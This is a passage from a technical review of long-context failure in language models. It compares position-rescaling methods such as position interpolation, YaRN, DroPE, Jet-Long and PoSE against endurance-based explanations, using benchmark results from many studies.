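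Training on more long examples doesn't always help. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) compares two mixtures of training documents, one with their natural range of lengths and one weighted towards the longest. Models trained on the natural mixture did as well or better, despite seeing fewer examples near 128,000 tokens. This fits poorly with a simple version of the account, in which more training at the longest distances is always better. It would fit a version in which models learn a general skill from many distances and apply it to the longest.

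The models that An and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have less room to improve. *Shuffle the Context* (2026) trains models with altered position numbers so that they rely less on exact positions. This substantially improved Llama 3 8B at 64,000 tokens. The gains were smaller for the newer Qwen3 4B, largely because it already scored close to the maximum on several RULER tasks at 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

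### A reported threshold at 43 percent of the window

The counts fall smoothly with distance, so the rarity of long distances does not by itself obviously explain a sudden collapse. But Wang, Min and Zou (2026) report one in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, which has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and its score on reading questions fell from 0.556 to 0.302 as inputs grew from 40 to 50 percent of the window. They put the threshold at 43.2 percent, or about 55,000 tokens, and attribute the collapse to a combination of causes, including training data made up mostly of shorter texts.

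The evidence for such an exact threshold is weak. Wang and colleagues left every text at its natural length to avoid the side effects of cutting or padding, so inputs of different lengths are different texts with different questions. The short texts come from SQuAD, a set of questions about brief passages, and the long ones from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about whole stories. The reported drop occurs within NarrativeQA's range of lengths, so the change of dataset doesn't directly explain it, but the longer stories may have harder questions.

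Four of the five methods for detecting the threshold looked for a peak only between 30 and 60 percent of the window, and the fifth only between 35 and 55, so their close agreement is less impressive than it seems. Before searching, the researchers also discarded every answer that scored exactly 0 or 1. Any answer that contained the reference answer scored 1, so they located the threshold using only partly correct answers.

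Wang and colleagues also claim support from RoPE. They assume a rotation of 0.0001 radians per token, which gives a full turn in about 62,800 tokens, or 49 percent of the window. But their formula multiplies that length by 0.4 to 0.5, which puts the predicted threshold at 19 to 24 percent of the window. They describe the assumed rotation as typical of models this size. It is close to that of the slowest pair in Llama 2, which has a base of 10,000. With a base of a million and the same head size, the slowest pair would need about 5 million tokens for a full turn, which would no longer match the observed threshold.

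It is also unclear whether this model was trained on sequences as long as 55,000 tokens. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that the developers of Qwen3, the next generation, combined several techniques so that it could handle inputs four times its training length. If Qwen2.5-7B's window was extended in a similar way, the drop might involve distances absent from its training. The same caution applies to Qwen2 72B's large gain from STRING, because the 128,000 tokens An and colleagues list for that model is the length its developers claim.

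## Rescaling or removing position signals

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. At that length the model averages 92 out of 100 on RULER's 13 tasks, but at about 16,000 tokens it averages 0.03. When Tang and colleagues reran the 16,000-token tests with the same weights but different position numbers, the average was 87.

This gain can't come from reduced processing, because the model still reads the same tokens, stores a key and a value for each, and lets every token attend to all earlier ones. The method, Jet-Long, adds some computation. Qwen3 models using it process prompts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens at 83 to 88 percent of their usual speed. If fatigue grew with the amount of processing, both versions of Llama 3 should have been equally impaired by the end of the prompt.

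This argument does not rule out damage that builds up along the text. New position numbers change what the first layer attends to, and therefore the vectors that later layers store, so unfamiliar positions could spoil those vectors a little at a time. But the damage would then start with the positions, and processing many tokens would not be enough to cause it.

### Squeezing 8,192 positions into 4,096

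Position interpolation is the simplest form of position rescaling. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied it to Meta's first LLaMA models in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. It changes position *m* to *mL*/*L*′, where *L* is the training length and *L*′ is the length of the new window.

To fit 8,192 tokens into Llama 2's 4,096 positions, the method halves every position number. Token 8,000 gets position 4,000 and token 8,001 gets position 4,000.5, which works in RoPE because an angle can take any value. A distance of 6,000 becomes 3,000. The slowest pair would have turned 54 degrees over the whole input, and now it turns 27, as it did in training. But adjacent tokens are now half as far apart as they were in training, so the fastest pair turns only 29 degrees between them instead of 57.

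Halving the positions has the same effect as halving the speed of every pair. Two later methods slow some pairs more than others, to keep neighbouring words distinct. Let *F* be the stretch factor *L*′/*L*, here 2.

- Position interpolation: *θₚ*′ = *θₚ*/*F*
- NTK-aware scaling: *θₚ*′ = *θₚ* *F*^(−2*p*/(*d*−2))
- YaRN: *θₚ*′ = *θₚ* [(1 − *γₚ*)/*F* + *γₚ*]

NTK-aware scaling began as a Reddit post in June 2023. It is named after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. The theory implies that networks struggle to learn fine detail when their inputs contain no fast-changing components. The method raises the RoPE base, in this example from 10,000 to about 20,200, which leaves the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions unchanged and slows the slowest pair by the full scaling factor.

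*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) sorts the pairs by how many turns they complete in training. For Llama models, *γₚ* is 0 for pairs that complete less than one turn, 1 for pairs that complete more than 32, and rises linearly in between. The table shows what share of its original speed each pair keeps when Llama 2's window doubles.

| Pair | Turns in training | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
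|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 53 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 63 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

NTK-aware scaling doesn't quite keep all the angles familiar. Over 8,192 tokens, pair 53 turns 128 degrees, although training took it only to 114.

Besides rescaling position signals, YaRN multiplies every attention score by (1 + 0.1 ln *F*)², which is 1.14 for a doubled window and 1.63 for one 16 times as long. This widens the gaps between scores, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens and counteracts dilution.

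### Prediction error without further training

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA 7B, which was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and has a perplexity of 4.05 at that length on their test documents. The scores below are for the methods applied without further training, with the stretch factor set to match the window.

| Method | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 6.18 | over 100 |
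| NTK-aware scaling | over 10 | over 10 |
| YaRN without the score multiplier | 4.11 | over 10 |
| YaRN | 3.65 | 3.45 |

Changing the rotations is enough to bring perplexity close to normal at four times the training length, but not at 16 times. The last two rows differ only in the score multiplier, so much of YaRN's success at 32,768 tokens comes from sharper attention. The equal-workload argument therefore shows only that strain was not the obstacle. NTK-aware scaling does badly at 8,192 tokens because some pairs leave the trained range. Its perplexity at that length is 4.24 when the stretch factor is set to 8 instead of 4.

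Chen and colleagues support interpolation with a mathematical bound that is about 600 times tighter for distances between trained ones than for distances beyond them. But the tighter bound limits only how far an in-between score can depart from a straight line joining the scores on either side, whereas the looser one limits the whole score. The tighter bound also stays the same however much the method compresses positions, because an in-between distance is never more than half a step from a whole one. Yet more compression clearly harms performance. With no further training, LLaMA 7B's perplexity on books rose from 7.2 at its original training length to 16 at four times that length and 112 at eight times. With unscaled positions, it was over 1,000 at both longer lengths. Peng and colleagues likewise found that the bound poorly predicts how models behave. It doesn't account for how much a model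 relies on telling neighbouring words apart.

### Two hundred training steps against ten thousand

Chen and colleagues also trained LLaMA 7B further on 8,192-token sequences, once with interpolated positions and once with ordinary ones. To measure the usable window, they hid a five-digit number in filler at 32 distances from the question and tested each distance ten times. They defined the window as the longest distance up to which the model always succeeded in at least two of the ten tries.

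With ordinary positions, the window was 2,304 tokens after 1,000 training steps and 2,560 after 10,000. With interpolated positions, it was the full 8,192 tokens at 200 steps, the earliest point measured. At 64 sequences per step, 10,000 steps is about 5.2 billion tokens of training, and 200 steps is about 105 million.

The model with ordinary positions had fifty times as much training on long sequences and still couldn't use them. It lacked a workable set of positions, and training on long input was too slow a way to provide one. Perplexity on books shows the same pattern. As context grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, perplexity rose from 7.21 to 7.69 after training with ordinary positions but fell from 7.13 to 6.95 after interpolation. Two successes in ten is a low bar, and a different training recipe might have done better with ordinary positions, but the gap is too large for either point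 to matter much.

Interpolation lowers accuracy on short texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about brief passages, LLaMA 7B scored 76.1 before its context window was extended, 73.2 after extension to 8,192 tokens and 64.7 after extension to 32,768. Chen and colleagues suspect that BoolQ requires close attention to word order, which interpolation blurs. The passages fit easily in the original window, so neither length nor fatigue can have caused the loss.

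### Low prediction error with poor retrieval

Rescaling may not fix long-context failure, even when it keeps perplexity low. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) compared a model using YaRN, with no further training, to the same model reading only the most recent part of the text, cropped to the training length. On inputs up to twice that length, both kept perplexity low but failed to find facts placed far from the question.

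They then hid a number at every depth of a long text and tested SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters and a training length of 2,048 tokens. With YaRN, it found the number 48 percent of the time at twice the training length, 26 percent at four times and 12 percent at eight times. A model that retrieved perfectly from the last 2,048 tokens and ignored the rest would score 50, 25 and 12.5 percent. Men and colleagues produced the same superficial ability by shrinking the RoPE base, and here it appears with YaRN, a widely used method.

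Gelberg and colleagues trace the failure to the slow pairs. Earlier research found that attention heads that track position, such as those that look at the previous token, rely mostly on fast pairs, while heads that match content rely mostly on slow ones. If a slow pair has not completed a turn in training, it must turn at most 1/*F* as fast to stay within its trained angles at *F* times the length. Any rescaling method must therefore slow the pairs that content matching depends on, which changes their angles most for distant tokens. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a head that tracks position behaved almost as before under YaRN, but a head that matches content moved much of its attention to different tokens around the hidden fact.

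They call this failure inevitable, which is too strong. One head of each kind illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that the mechanism causes the retrieval failures. The cropping pattern also doesn't appear in every model. Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B using YaRN without further training at 64,000 tokens, twice the model's native window. The model scored between 96 and 100 on the three RULER tasks that hide a single item, whereas a cropped model would find the item about half the time.

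Slow rotation is not harmful in itself, either. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 2.5 billion parameters in which the rotation speed of each pair was learned. The slowest pairs almost stopped rotating during training, and the models predicted text slightly better than ordinary RoPE models. The more likely problem is that weights adapted to one set of speeds have to work with another. How much mismatch a model can tolerate may depend on the task, so *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) uses a task-by-task diagnosis of failures to determine how to adjust the rotations.

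### Removing the position encoding

Gelberg and colleagues' own method, DroPE, removes the RoPE rotations from every layer of a trained model. They then continue training for a while at the original length so that the model can recalibrate, and test it on longer inputs.

Training starts with RoPE because attention patterns that depend on position develop slowly without it. In a model of about half a billion parameters trained on 16 billion tokens, final perplexity was 23.77 with no position encoding at any stage, 21.72 with RoPE throughout, and 21.73 when RoPE was removed for the last 2 billion tokens.

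These small models allow the fairest comparison of retrieval because they all had the same amount of training, on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each model had to find items among several hidden in a text twice that long. The table shows the percentage of successes.

| Model | Several keys asked for | One key among several | Several values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
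| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| No position encoding at any stage | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

The gains were larger for SmolLM. With DroPE, it found the single hidden number 75 percent of the time at twice the training length, 55 percent at four times and 52 percent at eight times. The last figure is more than four times YaRN's.

DroPE separates the effect of unfamiliar length from the effect of RoPE's rotations. Its model never trains on a sequence longer than 2,048 tokens, so an input of 16,384 is as unfamiliar in length as it is for the RoPE version. The DroPE model still finds the number about half the time. Unfamiliar length alone therefore can't explain why the RoPE version does so much worse, and most of the difference probably comes from the rotations.

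This conclusion is only probable because the SmolLM comparison changes other things too. Recalibration took 30 to 120 billion tokens of extra training, which the rescaled versions did not receive, although DroPE regained over 95 percent of SmolLM's short-text performance within 5 billion. The researchers also added a step that normalises queries and keys, mainly to keep training stable. They multiplied DroPE's attention scores by a factor tuned on text of the target length, about 1.21 at eight times the training length. Like YaRN's multiplier, this counteracts dilution, so the DroPE results don't show how a model performs on a longer sequence without compensation for the extra tokens.

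Removing position encoding also doesn't remove every position signal. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that models without position encoding still develop position information in their internal vectors. Past the training length, these vectors move outside the range seen in training, and attention can collapse. Finding a number in a long text is also an easy task, and models without position encoding failed on longer strings in the copying experiments by Wen and colleagues.

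On realistic tasks, DroPE's advantage is uneven. Averaged over all of LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents, SmolLM scored 13.8 with DroPE and 13.1 with YaRN. On one of these tasks, answering questions about a document, DroPE's advantage appeared on longer inputs. DroPE scored 33 and YaRN 34 on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, but between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens DroPE scored 30 and YaRN 20. On three LongBench tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 with DroPE, 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 with YaRN.

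Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), a separate group, have since used DroPE in a released model, described in *Olmo Hybrid*. The model has 7 billion parameters, and three quarters of its layers are recurrent, meaning that they carry a running summary from token to token. The group extended its context with YaRN and with DroPE, training on long text each time. On RULER, the YaRN version scored 92.8 and the DroPE version 92.2 at 4,000 tokens, but at 64,000 tokens YaRN scored 76.9 and DroPE 85.0. Because both versions were trained on long sequences, this result is weak evidence about unfamiliar length, but it suggests that rescaled rotations can still hurt performance after such training. Recurrent layers convey order by themselves, though, so this model depended less on RoPE than most do.

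### Familiar positions at 128,000 tokens

Jet-Long makes a cleaner comparison than DroPE because it doesn't change the weights, and a cleaner one than YaRN because it has no score multiplier. Like Self-Extend, it keeps exact positions for the nearest tokens (2,048 by default) and gives each group of *G* distant tokens the same position number. It sets *G* to the smallest whole number that keeps all positions within the trained range. For Llama 3 8B, *G* is 2 at 16,000 tokens and 16 at 128,000. As with STRING, every distance it uses is a whole number that occurred in training.

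| Llama 3 8B on RULER | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 91.5 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| YaRN, fixed factor | 63.4 | 57.3 | 37.8 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Jet-Long | 91.4 | 87.0 | 73.2 | 57.6 | 43.9 |

The collapse with ordinary positions fits the theory of unseen angles. *CoPE* (2026) calculates that 29 of this model's 64 pairs never complete a turn within 8,192 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, using familiar positions recovers about 95 percent of the loss. At 128,000, it recovers less than half, although no position is out of range.

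The rest of the loss has several possible causes. With *G* at 16, distant tokens have only coarse positions. Attention is also more diluted, the whole sequence is 16 times longer than any in training, and some RULER tasks may be harder at that length. Strain could also contribute, since this comparison doesn't rule out a smaller effect that appears only once the positions work. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lost less. It scored 74.7 at its native window of 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it scored 64.0 with Jet-Long and 26.8 with ordinary positions.

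When Tang and colleagues applied the shared numbers to all earlier tokens, instead of keeping exact positions for nearby ones, Qwen3-8B's score at 64,000 tokens fell from 83 to 5. Every position was still in the trained range, but the numbers no longer indicated the order of adjacent words.

Besides changing position signals, researchers can constrain a model during training to help it work beyond its training length. In 2023 Chen and colleagues suggested that limiting the size of queries and keys during training might prevent the extreme scores that appear at unseen distances. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tested a related constraint, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network's vectors during training. In a 3-billion-parameter model, dropout before the normalisation step gave only partial success at simple retrieval at twice the training length, and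 almost none beyond that. With dropout just before the linear layers, retrieval stayed perfect up to 256,000 tokens, 64 times the training length. On the full set of RULER tasks, however, this second version remained usable only up to four to eight times the training length.

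## Training on longer sequences

Jet-Long, which keeps the original weights, recovered less than half of Llama 3 8B's loss at 128,000 tokens. Developers who want a longer context window usually also change the weights by training the model further on long sequences.

### How developers extend a context window

Most training still uses short sequences, because attention compares every token with every earlier one and the computation this takes grows with the square of the length. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) put the usual length at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. Long sequences come late in training, in a comparatively short stage. NVIDIA, for instance, first trains its Nemotron models at 8,000 tokens and later extends them to a million.

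Xiong, Liu and colleagues at Meta described an early recipe in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023). They trained Llama 2 for another 400 billion tokens, on sequences of 32,768 tokens for the two smaller models and 16,384 for the two larger ones, and raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 500,000. With that base, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions turns less than 5 degrees over 32,768 tokens, well within the 27 degrees it covered in the original training.

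Training on long text helped little without the raised base. In early experiments with the original base, the model could not attend to tokens more than 4,000 to 6,000 positions back, even after extensive training on long sequences. Xiong and colleagues then compared four position methods, training a 7-billion-parameter model with each for 80 billion tokens and testing whether it could repeat the first sentence of its input. Only plain RoPE with the raised base maintained its performance up to 32,768 tokens. Later recipes use higher bases for longer windows. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) raises Llama 3's base of 500,000 to 8 million for 64,000 tokens and 128 million for 512,000.

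Developers usually mix long documents with short ones, but the share of long documents mattered little in one experiment. When Xiong and colleagues removed most of the long texts from Llama 2's training data, the extended model still scored 67 percent higher than Llama 2 on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. When they added long texts instead, the gain was 65 percent. Some of this gain came from the extended model's access to more of each prompt, since Llama 2 was given only the last 4,096 tokens.

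The long stage can also come very late in training. One model was trained on sequences of 32,768 tokens throughout, and another switched from 4,096 to 32,768 after 80 percent of its training. The switch saved 40 percent of the computation. The second model matched or nearly matched the first on three of four long-text tests and scored 3.6 points lower on the fourth.

### Scores before and after training

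*Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* reports scores at different input lengths for a more recent training method. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text and has a window of 32,000 tokens. They raised the base from 1 million to 4 million and trained it on 5 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 128,000. The test asks questions about long documents. For the two longest settings, they added unrelated documents to the input and kept the questions and evidence the same.

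| | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 52.2 | 48.9 | 38.1 | 19.5 |
| After | 59.6 | 55.8 | 55.1 | 52.5 |

The model lost 33 points between 64,000 and 512,000 tokens before training and 7 afterwards. The largest gains came at lengths that the training never reached, so the model can't have learned each length separately. The new base may account for some of these gains. Because the training data also consisted of questions about documents, some of the gain at 64,000 tokens may come from practice at the task.

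Such gains can come early in the long stage. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), after 30 billion of 117 billion tokens, RULER scores at every length were within about a point of their final values. Results also depend on training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). In *ArchSpace* (2026), a 10-billion-token stage gave a RULER score of 57.0 at 64,000 tokens with one learning rate and 51.9 with another. A drop in performance that remains after long-context training may therefore reflect poorly chosen settings.

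*EngGPT2* (2026) concludes that extending positions without long-context training is not enough. Its model without this training degraded sharply with length on RULER, while the model with it held up much better. But the model without long-context training used YaRN with a stretch factor of 16 and the other used a factor of 2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

### Familiarity or endurance

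These gains don't rule out fatigue, because training may have increased the model's endurance, as it does a runner's. In a neural network, endurance might mean weights that keep small errors from accumulating as the text goes on. Training on long sequences could produce such weights while also making long distances familiar.

Xiong and colleagues' comparison of position methods weakens this objection. Every variant had the same amount of training on 32,768-token sequences, but only one could use the full length, so training on long sequences was evidently not sufficient. It might still have been necessary, and the new base might only have allowed the model to benefit from it.

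To test that, researchers need to make large positions familiar to the model without giving it long inputs. Two training methods come close to this. They were developed mainly to save memory in training, as *Long Context Alignment with Short Instructions and Synthesized Positions* (2024) notes, so the tasks were not chosen to study strain.

### Large positions on short texts

In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained small models on sequences of at most 40 tokens. At each training step they drew position numbers at random from 1 to 2,048 and assigned them in ascending order, so a five-token sequence might have positions 31, 420, 988, 1,502 and 1,997. They then tested the models on sequences of 41 to 500 tokens, again with random positions.

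Random positions raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points across 15 artificial tasks. One task was to fill in the missing symbol in a string that appears twice, where guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy on it rose from 56.5 to 88.7 percent with RoPE, and from 54 to 100 percent with another encoding based on relative distance. An ordinary model trained on sequences of up to 500 tokens could also learn this task, but took about 35 times as long as the model with random positions to pass 90 percent. The model with random positions was trained on at most 40 tokens at a time, so its accuracy on longer sequences can't be the result of endurance built up by training on them.

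Other tasks hardly improved. Binary multiplication with RoPE went from 50.2 to 51.7 percent, so unfamiliar positions were not the main obstacle there. The models also produced each answer in a single pass, so the experiment doesn't test for strain from writing a long output. Ruoss and colleagues mention that attention becomes less concentrated on longer inputs, which their method does not address.

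*PoSE* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to pretrained language models. Its method, positional skip-wise training, splits a 2,048-token text into two chunks and adds a random jump to the position numbers of the second. To prepare a model for 16,384 tokens, it might give the first 800 tokens positions 0 to 799 and the other 1,248 tokens positions 10,800 to 12,047. Distances within each chunk are unchanged, while distances between tokens in different chunks run from 10,001 to 12,047. The split and the jump change with every example, so over many examples training covers the whole range. The method also applies position interpolation.

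Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B this way for 1,000 steps, about 131 million tokens. The table compares its perplexity on government reports with that of two other models, one trained with random positions and one trained on full-length sequences. All three used interpolation.

| Further training | 2K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.74 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Full-length, 16,384 tokens | 4.87 | 4.61 | 4.59 |
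| Random positions, 2,048 tokens | 11.63 | 11.54 | 15.16 |
| PoSE, 2,048 tokens | 4.84 | 4.60 | 4.60 |

PoSE did as well as full-length training while using texts an eighth as long. PoSE models also retrieved a five-digit number from a random place in the prompt at least 90 percent of the time, up to their target lengths of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. With interpolation and no further training, accuracy quickly fell to zero beyond 2,048 tokens. The model needed practice with the new positions, but not with long inputs.

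During its further training, the model never processed a text longer than those it had originally trained on, yet it could then find a number in texts up to 16 times as long. This is the best evidence here against the endurance objection, and it also counts against the idea that a model must fail on any sequence longer than those it has seen. Dilution was also new to the model but did not prevent retrieval.

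Still, both tests are easy to pass. A model can achieve good perplexity from nearby text alone, and Xiong and colleagues dismissed the hidden-number task as too simple because three of their four variants solved it perfectly. PoSE also did less well when Zhu and colleagues extended it to 128,000 tokens. With YaRN's rotations, perplexity on books rose from 9.3 at 32,000 tokens to 11.3 at 128,000, although more context should have lowered it. Compressed positions, dilution or strain could each explain the rise.

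Random positions worked badly in this comparison even on 2,048-token texts. Spreading 2,048 tokens over 16,384 positions puts neighbours about eight positions apart on average, which probably disrupts what the model has already learned about word order. *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly poor results on a version of LongBench, where a model with random positions scored 9.2, against 8.9 for plain Llama 2 7B and 21.2 for the same model extended with YaRN. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) describes a successor that draws fractional positions instead of whole ones and improves results on length-generalization tasks.

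Du, Huang and colleagues also point out that answers, as well as positions, can be unfamiliar. They trained models on strings of up to 10 binary digits and tested them on strings of up to 50. A model without position encoding could still predict the average of the digits, which always lies between 0 and 1. No model could predict the length of the string, because the right answers were larger than any in training. Training models to predict a transformed version of the length, such as one over its square root, greatly reduced the error.

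### A harder test of skipped positions

*LongRecipe* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on RULER. The training texts were 30 percent of the target length, except in the full-length runs. The paper's own method adds random jumps in the position numbers between many segments of a text, and selects sentences containing the kinds of token whose predictions change most after long-context training. It also retrains the model on the kinds of data used earlier in training and averages the resulting weights with the original ones, so its scores don't measure the effect of the position changes alone.

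| Training | Llama 3 8B, 80K | Llama 3 8B, 128K | Mistral 7B, 80K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length | 75.7 | 75.8 | 57.4 |
| Random positions | 71.4 | 71.5 | 65.1 |
| PoSE | 69.9 | 75.3 | 65.0 |
| LongRecipe | 74.5 | 76.0 | 67.2 |

For Llama 3, full-length training was 6 points better than PoSE at 80,000 tokens and about equal at 128,000. These runs are a weaker test of endurance than the original PoSE experiment because even the shortened texts, at about 24,000 and 38,000 tokens, were longer than the model's original 8,000-token window.

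Mistral's window was already 32,000 tokens, so training on texts of 24,000 tokens gave it no practice beyond that length. With PoSE, it still scored 65 at 80,000 tokens, compared with 57 after full-length training. The 57 is low enough to suggest that the full-length run was badly tuned, so I wouldn't conclude that training on short texts is better. But anyone who defends a strain account based on endurance has to explain why the model with less practice on long texts did so well.

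### What the long training text contains

Models given the same amount of training on long inputs can perform very differently, depending on the training task. In the vision-language study, two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B were each trained on 5 billion tokens. One was trained on questions whose answers drew on several pages, and its average score at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens rose from 50.6 to 56.9. The other was trained to transcribe whole documents, and its average fell to 33.2. Much of that drop occurred because the model had become less likely to answer questions. After further ordinary instruction training, it scored 53.8, still 3 points below the model trained on questions.

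Long documents also don't guarantee practice in using distant evidence. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven datasets that developers use to teach models to answer questions about long texts. When a document was ten times as long, the answers used only about 40 percent more of its passages. Overall, the answers drew on 12 percent of a document's passages, so a model trained on such data rarely needs to combine much of the text it reads.

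Training can remove an ability the model already has. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies hybrid models, which use ordinary attention in some layers and recurrent layers elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned the models either on reasoning traces (worked solutions to mathematics problems) or on ordinary instructions and answers. They then tested whether the models could retrieve a single hidden item, using three versions of the task, the second and third harder than the first. These are the results for HypeNet-9B at 256,000 tokens.

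| HypeNet-9B | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100 | 67.2 | 52.0 |
| After reasoning traces | 100 | 9.4 | 22.8 |
| After reasoning traces, with old query and key weights | 100 | 19.6 | 42.6 |
| After ordinary instructions | 100 | 78.4 | 86.8 |

Zhou and colleagues argue that each step in a reasoning trace depends mostly on the steps just before it, so training adjusts queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, mainly for short distances. To check this, they restored the original query and key weights and kept the rest of the fine-tuning. That recovered about two thirds of the loss on version 3 but only a sixth on version 2, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

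Input length can't explain the difference between the rows, because every model read 256,000 tokens and had the same architecture. The model that scored 9.4 on version 2 still scored 100 on version 1, so it had not lost the general ability to work at that length. At 32,000 tokens, the reasoning traces raised the score on version 2 from 64.2 to 89.0. These results are consistent with a model that has learned to look in the wrong places when the evidence is far away.

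The damage varies by model. HypeNet-5B fell only from 93.4 to 83.6 on version 2 at 256,000 tokens. With reasoning traces about code, HypeNet-9B dropped to 22.4 on the same test. With the same traces, HypeNet-5B rose from 75.2 to 91.4 on version 3, according to the paper's table, though the paper's text treats this case as a loss. The study doesn't show that models with ordinary attention in every layer would be affected in the same way.

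### A cost on short tests

Training on longer sequences can hurt performance. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the length of the training window. At every model size, performance peaked at intermediate windows, about 2,048 tokens for question answering and 8,192 for language modelling.

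These are mostly short tests with no text beyond the task, so the decline is not a failure on long inputs. The questions mainly tested knowledge stored in the weights. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that when the training context already contains useful information, a model has less need to store it. They separately fine-tuned Qwen3 models on questions accompanied by eight documents. Models trained with more documents from the question's own subject did better when given helpful documents at test time and worse when given none.

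Unfamiliarity with short contexts may also play a part here. Every prediction in a 2,048-token window has fewer than 2,048 tokens before it, compared with only a quarter of the predictions in an 8,192-token window. If the total number of training tokens is fixed, a model trained with the longer window therefore gets less practice at the short lengths these tests use.

This drawback may not appear in larger training runs. Xiong and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model improved from 68.9 to 71.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after long-context training. But that training added 400 billion tokens, including new data, whereas Uzunoglu and colleagues held the total number of training tokens fixed.

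## A long positional gap without a long input

Training on long sequences gives a model practice with both long distances and large amounts of text at once, so if the model improves, we can't tell which kind of practice it needed. A positional gap separates the two by adding distance without adding text. Du and colleagues, who found that a model got an algebra problem wrong once 25,000 spaces followed it, ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. Liu (2026) repeated it in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* and added a control with ordinary visible text.

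### Evidence, filler, question

Du and colleagues built long prompts out of short problems that models usually solve. They split each problem into a question and evidence containing everything needed to answer it, then put the evidence first, the question last and filler in between. One task, VarSum, lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them. The others come from standard tests: GSM8K (school mathematics, with the reasoning steps included in the evidence), MMLU (with the answer options included in the question) and HumanEval (writing short programs).

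The filler was essays by Paul Graham, blank spaces, or masked tokens, which the model can't attend to. In a fourth arrangement, the spaces came first and the evidence was right next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| | Score without filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
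| Llama 3.1 8B, VarSum | 96 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 88 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral 7B, VarSum | 68 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 71 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 54 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | 35 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

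Small differences in this table mean little, because the researchers ran each experiment once. Mistral's GSM8K score without filler ranged from 64.2 to 70.6 across the four experiments, and Llama's masked loss on VarSum was 70 points at 26,250 tokens but 50 at 30,000.

To check that the models could still find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked them in separate runs to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, counting any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama copied 97 percent of the MMLU problems exactly, the same as without filler, although its accuracy on them had dropped by 24 points. Other cases are less clear because copying also declined. On VarSum, Llama's exact copies fell from 100 to 83 percent while its accuracy fell from 96 to 11 percent. Mistral's copying on MMLU fell by 29 points at 30,000 tokens, but at 15,000 tokens its copying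 was intact and its accuracy had already fallen by 17 points.

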